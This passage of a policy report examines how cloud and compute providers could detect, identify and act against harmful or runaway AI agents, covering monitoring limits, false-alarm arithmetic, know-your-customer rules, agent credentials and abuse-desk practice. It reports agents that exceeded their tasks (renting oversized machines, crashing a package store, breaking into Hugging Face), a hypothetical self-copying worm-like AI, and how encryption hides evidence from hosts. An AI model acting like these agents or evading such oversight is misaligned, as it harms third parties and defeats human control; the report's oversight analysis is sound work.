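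Prompts are the most revealing record, because they may state the agent's goal in words. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state was using its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe this case in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. They think the attackers made themselves easier to catch by running the campaign through one company's product.

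A compute provider holds such evidence only if it also serves the model, and AWS and Google keep only part of it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss monitoring in a paper on the limits of regulating AI models alone. They suggest that providers that serve the model could use an automated filter and open a customer's logs only when it finds strong signs of a specific misuse, such as the development of a pathogen. They are much more doubtful about monitoring tenants who rent hardware and run their own models. Reading those tenants' content might require advances in confidential computing, and even then Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

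A host often has the technical means to look inside a machine it rents out. The software that divides one physical computer among several tenants can read a tenant's memory and list its running programs without installing anything on the tenant's system. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) calls this virtual machine introspection and recommends using it mainly to look for outgoing attacks. It could reveal the agent's programs, and perhaps its prompts before they are encrypted. But Heim and colleagues report that providers have designed their services so that they typically cannot inspect or keep tenants' code and data. The section on privacy discusses whether the law would let providers change this.

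Tenants can also close this route by using confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a model's prompts, answers and trained parameters normally sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, where the host could read them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted in the processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the connections between the two, so the host can run the work but can't read or alter it. Azure and Google Cloud sell machines with this protection, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and several smaller companies offer models that run on them. In those services, even the company running the model may be unable to see the prompts.

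*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that confidential computing reduced the amount of text a model could process on H100 chips by 4% to 8%. A tenant with something to hide can therefore remove the most informative evidence while losing only a few per cent of its computing capacity. The provider would still see the account, the size of the machine, the hours, the power use and the addresses and volumes of traffic, but these records are the least useful for judging the tenant's purpose. Tenants with medical or commercial secrets also have good reasons to use this protection, so using it does not prove misbehaviour.

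### Why agents are harder to find than training runs

Unlike a giant training run, an agent does not stand out by its size. Bollinger and colleagues note that an agent using a hosted model can run from an ordinary laptop. They estimate that a very active one might generate five million tokens (words or parts of words) a day for about $75, most of which would go to the model service. An agent that runs its own advanced model leaves a bigger trace. The cybersecurity director they interviewed put the minimum at eight to 16 AI chips, and at 72 or more for some designs, which is still far fewer than 60,000.

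Some misuse takes a lot of computing, such as searching large amounts of code for weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues consider whether providers could spot it from sudden increases in use. They doubt that it would use enough computing to stand out, or that it would keep standing out as honest customers used more.

Agents also look like ordinary automation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that companies now use authorised agents to manage their computer systems, and that a malicious agent can use the same tools. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that distinguishing agents from people by their technical traces would be "futile", and recommended treating an agent like a human intruder. That advice suits compute providers because they can respond to an outgoing attack without knowing whether an AI model is behind it. A law requiring them to identify agents would therefore make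 them do the hardest part of detection for little benefit.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect agents to vary their behaviour much more than conventional attack software does. This would weaken methods that rely on recognising behaviour seen before, so they think detection could fall well behind attacks. In 2025, Google researchers documented malware designed to have a language model rewrite its code every hour. But the forecast applies better to criminals who want to stay hidden than to agents that are out of control. The agent that scanned DN42, for example, rented far larger machines than it needed, and OpenAI's agents crashed their own package store. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed regarded doing far more than a task requires as one of the best signs of an agent out of control.

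A provider may see only a small part of an operation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on the Mexican government that combined models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they expect attackers to spread their work across more models and cloud companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already used the services of several companies. A storage host has little reason to suspect a user who logs in with a valid password and uploads files.

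### How many alerts would be right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful agents are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 tenants, of whom 100 host a harmful agent. Its detector flags 90% of those 100 tenants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts will be correct.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

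Here p is the share of tenants who host a harmful agent, d is the share of those tenants the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of other tenants it flags. If p is 0.01% and d is 90%, the result depends almost entirely on f.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
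| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be right, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about one innocent tenant in 11,000. None of the tests on agent traffic comes close to showing a rate that low. Deep Fingerprinting wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless runs in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and at that rate fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. Some other methods raised no false alarms, but 189 harmless runs are too few to tell a rate of zero from one of 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below one in 11,000, researchers would have to run it on about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Heim and colleagues worried that an error rate of 5% might be too high even for recognising training runs, where a provider has only a few customers to check.

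The number of harmful agents in the example is an assumption. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that policymakers have almost no data on how common autonomous attacks are. If one tenant in 1,000 hosted a harmful agent, instead of one in 10,000, almost half the alerts from a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be correct.

The number of false alerts also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. If it judges every tenant once a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alerts a day. If errors were independent from day to day, the detector would wrongly flag almost 30,000 tenants at least once in a month. At half an hour per alert, checking one day's alerts would take about 545 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of work for one person.

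Providers can improve these odds by triaging alerts so that people examine only the most serious. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly 62% of the remaining alerts are true. The second check has to use different evidence, because if both checks respond to the same burst of traffic, they will make the same mistakes. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining a prompt filter with a check for sudden rises in computing, and exempting verified customers whose use fits their stated purpose. Only providers that serve models could do this.

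Results from practice are more modest. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike looks for customers who misuse its product. Scoring cases by risk cut monthly alerts by 30% and increased coverage of abuse by 35%. In the example, removing 30% of the alerts without losing any true ones would raise the share that are correct from 8% to 12%.

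A provider could instead watch fewer tenants. If it could pick out 10,000 tenants that together hosted half of the harmful agents, the original detector would raise 45 true alerts and about ten false ones, so more than 80% of its alerts would be correct. But it would miss 55 harmful agents instead of ten. The provider would also need a way to choose the 10,000. It can use size to pick out training runs, but nobody has shown an equally good criterion for agents.

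Complaints from outsiders help narrow the provider's search. Suppose outsiders complain about 1,000 tenants, and 50 of them host a harmful agent. Even the poor detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would then flag 45 of the 50 and only nine or ten of the others, so again more than 80% of its alerts would be right. The true figure would probably be lower, because innocent tenants who attract complaints are likely to have odd-looking traffic. Complaints also arrive only after somebody has noticed the harm and reported it. But they give the provider a reason to examine a particular tenant, and traffic records that are nearly useless for searching a million tenants can then help show whether that tenant hosts a harmful agent.

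## Checking who the customer is

A complaint may lead a compute provider to one tenant's account, but the name and address on that account may be false. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to ensure that each account belongs to a real, traceable person or company. Banks have run them for decades. Since 2021 the US government has been trying to extend them to cloud computing, first to catch foreign hackers and later to keep track of large AI training runs.

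### How banks do it

When a bicycle shop opens a business account at a US bank, the bank must identify the shop, find out who ultimately owns or controls it, and verify both. The bank must also judge how likely the account is to be used for crime, and look more closely if the risk is high. It then monitors the account for as long as it stays open and reports suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) traces these duties to the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a unit of the US Treasury, enforces them.

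The identity check makes the monitoring useful. A bank that knows its customer sells bicycle parts can tell that nightly transfers to a shell company abroad don't fit the business. The bank also sees the amount, sender and recipient of every payment, which is a much better record of the customer's activity than a cloud company gets from server traffic.

The banks' experience also shows how such rules fail. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Others hide behind shell companies. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent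 $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022.

Banking also has an international standards body, which cloud computing lacks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. This makes it harder for money launderers to move to a country with lax rules.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute

In 2023, Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the customers of advanced AI computing, and Egan and Heim worked out how the US government could require them. They wanted the government to know who was training the most powerful models. They also wanted to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent the advanced American chips they could not buy.

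The checks would apply only to customers whose work reached a threshold, measured in total computing operations. A provider can estimate this from its bills, since it charges by the chip-hour:

total operations = number of chips × hours × operations each chip performs per hour

Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models at the time. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the threshold would have covered only a handful of models. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods reduce the computing a model needs.

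Providers would set alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing than the threshold or far more. Orders of this size also usually go through a sales team, so the provider would know about them in advance.

The provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also collect the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of senior staff and of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would check these details against official registers, ask broadly what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer planned to sublet it. Afterwards it would watch for signs of use that did not fit the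 stated purpose, such as training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models.

The provider would record which customers it had supplied above the threshold and which it had refused. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for much more computing than leading models need. These signs concern who the customer is and how much computing it wants to rent, so a customer could match the profile without any sign that it had harmed anyone.

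A new unit in the Department of Commerce would design the scheme with industry and enforce it. It could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer who broke the rules. Egan and Heim urged the unit to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations from the start, so that providers would not ignore the rules as banks had ignored theirs before 1985. They also suggested rewards for employees who report violations.

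Egan and Heim left the everyday running of finished models out of their scheme. But in a footnote, they consider an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They argue that providers should make sure a legitimate legal entity is behind each renter. The main scheme would do little against such a worm, which could stay below the threshold by renting many small machines. Egan and Heim also suggest a lighter check for every customer who rents infrastructure, building on a 2021 order by President Trump, and this is more relevant to agents.

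### The US rule that stalled

The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, directed the U.S. Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of foreign account holders (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also called for reports about foreign customers who train large AI models. The department covered both identity checks and reports in a proposed rule of 29 January 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

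The identity checks would apply to accounts of any size, from a free trial to a whole physical server, although each provider could adapt its procedures to its own size and risks. Before opening an account, the provider would establish whether the customer and its owners were American. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply. Otherwise, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and verify the customer's identity from documents or in some other way. It would also record the internet addresses from which the customer managed the account, with dates and times. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to run the same checks on their own customers, and the American provider would have to drop resellers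 that persistently failed to do so.

The training reports were a separate duty. A provider would have 15 days to report once it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer, how it paid, the estimated number of operations, the planned start and end dates, and the main type of AI chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its trained models and list any thefts or break-ins in the previous four years. The draft's list of dangerous abilities included evading human control through deception. So the drafters had considered AI that escapes its operators, but they required reports only about training it, not about running it.

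A provider could avoid the identity checks by getting the department to approve a programme against abuse. The provider would list warning signs, including suspicious account activity and complaints from outsiders, then look for them and respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. This programme would be better suited to dealing with misbehaving agents than the identity checks, because the provider would respond to what an account does, whoever owns it.

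The rule appears to have stalled. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports. The identity checks rested on his own earlier order, but they have made no visible progress either. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) records that public comments closed on 29 April 2024 and gives the status since then as "processing consultation". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, would have enforced much of the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the bureau's work from January 2025 to June 2026, lists no final version.

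### Export controls reach the cloud

The US government has meanwhile focused on China's access to chips. In 2009, BIS concluded that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled technology, such as advanced chips, through the cloud. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins report. It was still a bill on 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it. A day later, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily.

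Providers could hardly comply with a licensing rule under the Remote Access Security Act without knowing who their customers were, but the Act would not explicitly require them to check identities. It would apply only to controlled technology, so it would not cover an agent on an ordinary server. Its supporters disagree about its scope. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

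In November 2026, BIS regulated the supply of chips rather than the rental of computing power. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers and those customers' owners. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

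American export rules now require some data centres to investigate whether a customer is really a Chinese AI company, but they do not require cloud companies to find out who is renting an ordinary server.

### Agents that would pass

Egan and Heim's threshold would miss almost every agent. Bollinger and colleagues estimated that a very active agent costs $75 a day. At that rate, it would take more than 1,800 years to spend the $50 million that GPT-4's training cost. Even an agent that runs its own advanced model needs far fewer chips than the roughly 760 in the November rule.

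To catch agents, a legislator would have to set the threshold low enough to cover an ordinary server, and the provider would then have to check nearly everyone. The 2024 proposal set it that low for foreigners. Under that proposal, a provider would have checked the bicycle shop's owner thoroughly if she were Canadian but stopped early if she were American. That distinction made some sense for a rule against foreign hackers. But an agent that departs from its instructions does the same damage whatever its operator's nationality, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, OpenAI.

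Even a universal check would confirm only who opened an account. Somebody else may be using it, as happened at Organization 1 in July 2026 and at the small agency whose AWS keys were stolen. Checking the account holder's passport and proof of address would have made no difference in either case.

Hijacked software raises the same problem even when no password has leaked, as with Modal's tenant. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page also runs on an account in its operator's name.

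Resellers make it harder to tell who is ultimately using a machine. A large cloud provider may rent servers to a company that sells code sandboxes, and that company may rent the sandboxes to another that builds agents for small shops. Each company may know only its direct customers. The 2024 proposal would have required checks at some of these levels, but it applied only to services on which customers can run software they choose. It probably would not have covered a company that sold shops a finished agent, so nobody would have had to check who the shops were.

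A determined criminal can also use a shell company or pay somebody else to open the account. Egan and Heim expected developers to divide a large training run among several accounts, as people split bank deposits to stay below reporting thresholds. Operators of agents would not need to do that, because each agent already uses little compute.

### What a verified name is good for

A verified identity is most useful after something has gone wrong, because it gives the host a person to contact. The 2024 proposal required a telephone number and periodic checks that the customer's details were still correct. These records would also help the host find the owner of an abandoned agent before deciding whether to switch the machine off.

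Large business customers, such as ROME's developers, are usually easy to reach already, so new checks would help most with small accounts opened under false or incomplete names.

Verified identities also help a provider link accounts. After closing an account, the provider can search for others with the same owner, payment card or administrator's IP address. Otherwise, a banned operator can return under a new name. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to explain how they would keep out foreigners who had failed verification.

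Linking accounts at different companies is harder, because US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They also note that US competition authorities have said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the comparison only works if both companies verify their customers well, because a false name would prevent a match.

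The third benefit is deterrence. A shop owner who is tempted to use an agent to attack a rival may decide against it if the host has her verified name. A hacker working for a foreign government has less to fear, and an agent acting against its operator's wishes may not be deterred at all. The Bank of Boston case suggests that enforcement changes how companies and their customers behave, but some customers responded by getting better at hiding.

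For most agents, a light check would provide much of this benefit. A working telephone number and a verified payer would let a host reach the bicycle shop's owner. Collecting every director's home address might be reasonable when the customer is a company about to spend $50 million on training, but it would add little for the shop.

A check at sign-up could also make it harder for an agent, such as the worm-like AI in Egan and Heim's footnote, to open its own account. But an agent may not need one, since it can use its operator's account, as in the DN42 case, or somebody else's, as in the July incident. In the DN42 case, a spending limit on the operator's account would have been more useful than another identity check.

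### Credentials for the agents themselves

Even if a host knows who rents a machine, the competitor's technician still sees only an internet address. Agent identifiers are meant to give outsiders more information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe them as lasting credentials that an agent attaches to its traffic and that the recipient can verify cryptographically.

In a typical design, an issuer registers the agent and links it to its operator. The agent signs each request with a secret key. The website checks the signature with the matching public key, which shows that the request came from the registered agent and that nobody altered it on the way. If the shop's agent signed its requests this way, the competitor could block that one agent or complain to the issuer or the shop, without going through the host.

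Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that governments require or reward the use of agent identifiers, starting with critical infrastructure such as water and power companies. They also want governments to agree on common standards before companies settle on incompatible ones. Several organisations could then recognise the same agent and compare what it had done on their systems. At present, defenders have almost no records showing which of their visitors are agents.

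A malicious operator can leave the credential off, and the agent's requests then look like those of any other program or browser. A public website could refuse automated visitors without a credential, but it would first have to distinguish them from people, which is hard when some agents already present themselves as ordinary browsers. As long as so few honest agents carry credentials, a website can't infer an agent's intentions from a missing one.

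A water company's control system has no anonymous visitors to serve, so it can reject any connection without a credential. That makes critical infrastructure a sensible place to start. Starting there would not have helped DseWiki, which anyone could edit.

A hijacked agent raises another difficulty, because it still has its operator's valid credential. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend research into runtime attestation, which provides evidence of what software is running. It could reveal that somebody had replaced the agent's program, but it would be less useful against prompt injection, which changes only the text the program reads. In that case the victim could at least use the credential to find the operator, who would want to know about the hijacking.

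So identifiers would mainly help when an honest operator's agent misbehaves. They would make complaints faster and more accurate, but they could not replace a host's own records about tenants who don't want to be identified.

### Objections from industry and civil liberties

The industry's most obvious objection is cost. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect only a few customers of a few large companies, which could afford it. This is a good defence of checks on giant training runs, but it fails for agents, because a scheme for agents would have to cover small servers, and therefore most customers and every small provider. The 2024 proposal partly met the objection by letting providers scale their procedures to their size. But providers would still have had to certify those procedures to the government every year, which small ones might have found expensive.

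Another objection, which Egan and Heim concede, is that customers who value privacy might move to countries with looser rules if the United States acted alone. They recommend common standards with Europe, Japan and other partners, and see the threat of withholding American chips as a last resort. That threat might work on a country that wants a large AI data centre, but it has much less force over ordinary servers, which need no advanced AI chips and which an agent can use just as well.

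One civil-liberties objection to identity checks is that they remove anonymity. A dissident who publishes from abroad, or a journalist who investigates organised crime, may have good reasons to rent a server without giving a name. Thieves and governments also want identity records, and a stated aim of the 2024 proposal was to make it easier for law enforcement to request them.

Egan and Heim answer the privacy objection by pointing out that providers would look only at customers' identities and at usage figures they already have for billing, not at customers' code or data. This addresses the fear that a host would read confidential work, but customers would still lose their anonymity. Egan and Heim also say that companies already keep such identity information ready for their banks. That is true of a firm training a large model, but it is less reassuring for a dissident. The 2024 proposal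 would have required providers to limit access to the records, for example by encrypting them, which would reduce the risk of theft but would not stop a lawful government request.

Checks based on nationality can also be unfair. Under Egan and Heim's suggested profiles, a provider might report a company to the government partly because one of its directors works with a research institute in a country of concern. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary bar new accounts from an entire country for up to a year at a time if significant numbers of people there used American servers for cyberattacks. The Secretary would first have had to consider the effect on legitimate business. Providers would also have needed procedures for customers whose identity they could not verify, possibly including some form of redress. That would matter most to people with few official documents, who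 can fail an identity check even if they have done nothing wrong.

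## Acting on complaints from outsiders

A technician who traces a flood of requests to a rented server needs somewhere to send a complaint. Internet service providers (ISPs) have handled complaints since the 1990s, mostly about spam and infected computers. Their record is a useful guide for compute providers because researchers have tested in controlled experiments what happens after a complaint.

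### How abuse desks began

*Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) set out standard email addresses for organisations on the internet. Complaints about "inappropriate public behaviour" go to a mailbox called "abuse" at the provider's main domain, so the sender need not know which of the provider's machines is involved. The team that reads this mailbox is called the abuse desk. Crocker foresaw that people could easily flood such a well-known address with junk, and that two automatic reply systems might keep answering each other.

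Spam blocklists gave providers a reason to read complaints, which a standard address for receiving them had not. A blocklist names internet addresses that have sent spam, and mail companies use it to decide what to refuse. If the list covers a large part of a provider's network, innocent customers' mail bounces too, and they call the provider. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, count these support calls among the costs that push ISPs to act.

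Providers soon received more complaints than people could read. An average-sized ISP or hosting company can receive thousands a day, about anything from infected machines to copyright and child abuse images, according to *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017). The industry therefore agreed on shared formats that software can read, such as the Abuse Reporting Format and the Incident Object Description Exchange Format.

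### From a complaint to a disconnection

Three engineers at the US cable company Comcast wrote *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (RFC 6561; Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012), which describes good practice for ISPs when malware on a customer's computer is attacking strangers. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) shows how one European ISP with several million customers followed such practice.

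1. Receipt. The European ISP did not search its own network. It relied on daily lists from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tracks infected machines.
2. Matching. The ISP looks up which customer had the reported address at the reported time. Addresses pass from one customer to another, so it needs an exact time and its own record of who had which address. Livingood and colleagues advise keeping that record only as long as this work requires.
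3. Checking. Staff look for a second piece of evidence, because the report may be wrong. The machine can do more damage while they look, so Livingood and colleagues advise warning the customer when in doubt.
4. Warning. The ISP can email, telephone, write or text. Malware with access to the customer's mailbox can delete an email, and the customer may take a call for telemarketing, so it is safer to use more than one route.
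5. Quarantine. The ISP puts the connection into a "walled garden", from which the customer can reach only a few useful sites. The European ISP allowed 41, including antivirus tools, webmail and online banks. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection. Customers could release themselves twice in 30 days by filling in a form, but the third time they had to ask the staff.
6. Disconnection. If the customer does not respond, the ISP can suspend the service. A hosting company can also take down an infected website or clean it itself.

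Quarantine predates these documents. In *Quarantining infected hosts*, Ramasubramanian (2007) told other network operators that "quite a lot of ISPs" were already good at it, and gave Bell Canada as an example.

### The botnet programmes

A botnet is a network of infected machines that a criminal controls remotely. By 2010, most spam came from botnets, and governments were asking whether ISPs should clean them up. Van Eeten and colleagues measured where the machines were by using a spam trap, a set of email addresses that nobody had published or used, so anything sent to them was almost certainly spam. Between 2005 and 2008, about 138 million IP addresses connected to the trap.

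Ten of the world's thousands of ISPs accounted for about 30% of the infected machines' addresses, and 50 accounted for more than half. A government could therefore tackle much of the problem by talking to a few dozen well-known companies.

The number of infected machines also varied by a factor of 100 or more between ISPs of similar size, and by at least ten among ISPs within the United States or within Germany. The same 34 ISPs were among the 50 with the most infected machines in all four years. Since ISPs in one country face the same laws, van Eeten and colleagues concluded that each had considerable freedom to decide how much to do about infections.

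Several countries tried to get internet service providers (ISPs) to do more about customers' infected computers. Under government pressure, Australia's largest ISPs wrote a voluntary code for contacting infected customers and filtering their connections. Germany paid for a call centre to help people clean their computers. The largest Dutch ISPs, with more than 90% of the market, signed a covenant to tackle botnets, and nine ISPs later helped set up AbuseHUB, a clearing house that collects reports and passes them to the right network. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology considered using the Australian code as a model for voluntary guidance. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and others objected that the code had not significantly improved clean-up.

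The Dutch results are among the best, but they do not show whether the programme worked. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), a report to the Dutch government, compared infection rates in 60 countries. Among ISPs in countries with mature anti-botnet programmes, only those in Finland consistently did better than the Dutch. But Dutch clean-up had begun to speed up before AbuseHUB opened, so the clearing house may only have been part of an improvement already under way.

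Most programmes also handled too few machines. Van Eeten and colleagues wrote in the AbuseHUB report that about 1% of Windows computers were infected at any time, and that the number infected was roughly 100 times the number of notices the German and Spanish national centres had sent. Their 2010 paper described an ISP with more than four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. At an infection rate of 1%, more than 40,000 of its customers would have been infected.

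### Do complaints get results?

In an experiment reported in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) sent detailed notices about some websites that were spreading malware, brief notices about others and none about the rest. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without any. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Brief notices worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another sender did not improve cleanup.

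The sender's identity seems to matter less than the evidence. In a similar trial, described in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* and summarised in *Let Me Out!*, reports about infected websites came from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports increased clean-up, but the researchers found no evidence that the sender's reputation made a difference.

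Hosting companies do not always pass complaints on. In another test that Çetin and colleagues summarise, researchers rented space from 22 hosting companies, staged break-ins on their own websites and complained about them. Only one company warned its customer after the first complaint, and half did after the second.

The best evidence on quarantine comes from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019). The researchers studied customers whose cameras, recorders or other devices were infected with Mirai, malware that attacks such devices. They randomly assigned 123 customers of an ISP to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. They counted a device as clean only if it stayed out of their infection data for a further 21 days. The last row of the table shows the same ISP's business customers, who received no notices and were not randomly assigned.

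| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined and emailed | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, not told | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference, but quarantine cut the median infection time from almost three days to about one. The groups were small, but a gap as large as the one between quarantined customers and those who were not told would arise by chance in only about 4% of such trials. *Tell me you fixed it*, a study of 1,688 customers whose home servers attackers could misuse, supports this finding, with 87% of quarantined customers fixing the problem.

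Most of the Mirai infections ended without any notice, partly because restarting a device removes the malware. Business customers' infections lasted much longer, and Çetin and colleagues suspect this is because businesses switch their devices off less often. A rented server normally runs day and night, so a host can't count on a restart to remove a misbehaving agent.

Quarantine also harmed some customers. *Let Me Out!* covers 1,208 quarantined customers, of whom 10% complained about losing their service and 3% threatened to leave. Some ran shops, restaurants or, in one case, a small medical clinic on a home connection. Payment terminals stopped working, and two owners said they had to close their shops until the problem was fixed. The ISP never quarantined its official business customers. Almost all of a compute provider's tenants resemble those business customers or could be harmed more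 by quarantine, since one account may run a hospital's booking system alongside the agent.

### McColo

Cutting off a single host can sometimes achieve more than sending thousands of notices. In November 2008, the two internet providers of McColo, a hosting company in California, disconnected it after Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, showed them evidence that criminals were controlling large botnets from its servers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, because the infected home computers no longer received commands. The criminals then set up control servers elsewhere, and by spring 2009 spam was back near its old level.

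For agents that use a hosted model, the model service is in a similar position. By closing the operator's account, it can stop every agent that depends on that account, even if the agents run on several clouds. An abuse desk that receives a complaint about one agent can therefore do more good by alerting the model service than by closing one server. As with McColo, the effect may be temporary, because a determined operator can open another account or switch to an open-weight model.

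### Why some providers acted and others did not

No law required McColo's suppliers to disconnect it, and most ISPs that cleaned up infected machines did so voluntarily. These ISPs wanted to stay off blocklists, save the cost of support calls and keep the respect of other networks. In Australia, the government also pressed them to act. Infected machines also waste the ISP's own capacity.

The ISP pays for the clean-up while most of the benefit goes to strangers, which economists call an externality. The main expense is helping confused customers. In the Mirai study, some ran antivirus software on a computer when the infected device was something else. An ISP that does nothing still benefits from the cleaner internet that its rivals pay for. Çetin and colleagues expected these weak incentives to make quarantine hard to expand, even though it worked.

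Compute providers have similar reasons to hold back, and the largest may face less pressure from blocklists. A website can easily refuse all traffic from a small host, but refusing all of Azure or AWS would also cut off many legitimate services. Van Eeten and colleagues found that larger ISPs had slightly fewer infected machines per customer than smaller ones, although some researchers had made the same argument about ISPs that were "too big to block". Large companies can afford a proper abuse desk, so their size is no reason to expect neglect.

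Big customers might supply the missing pressure on hosts to act on complaints. In *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* (CircleID, 2026), Justin Philip Flores recounts how a few large mail companies began requiring proof of a message's origin, and other senders complied because they wanted their mail delivered. He wants governments to use their purchasing power in the same way for AI services, and discloses that he has written a technical standard for the purpose. His proposal concerns model output, but a government could also refuse to rent servers from a host that ignores complaints.

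### What a complaint about an agent should contain

Vasek and Moore's result suggests that the content of a complaint determines whether it is effective. The technician at the bicycle shop's competitor could write a useful one from an ordinary server log.

| Item | Why the host needs it |
|---|---|
| Source address, with the port number if known | Several tenants may share one address, and the port can separate them |
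| Exact start and end times, with the time zone | A sandbox may exist for only five minutes before another tenant gets the address |
| The address or account that the agent contacted | The host can look for the same connection in its own records |
| A few lines of the log, or copies of what the agent posted | Staff can judge the harm without reading the tenant's data |
| The damage, and whether it is continuing | This decides how urgent the case is |
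| Any name or credential the agent gave | It may identify the operator or the model service |
| A person to contact, and consent to pass the complaint on | The operator may need to ask questions or repair the damage |

The complainant should not have to prove that an AI agent was responsible, since the host can stop an attack without knowing that. But mentioning a suspicion helps, because the host then knows to ask the tenant about agents and not to rely on email.

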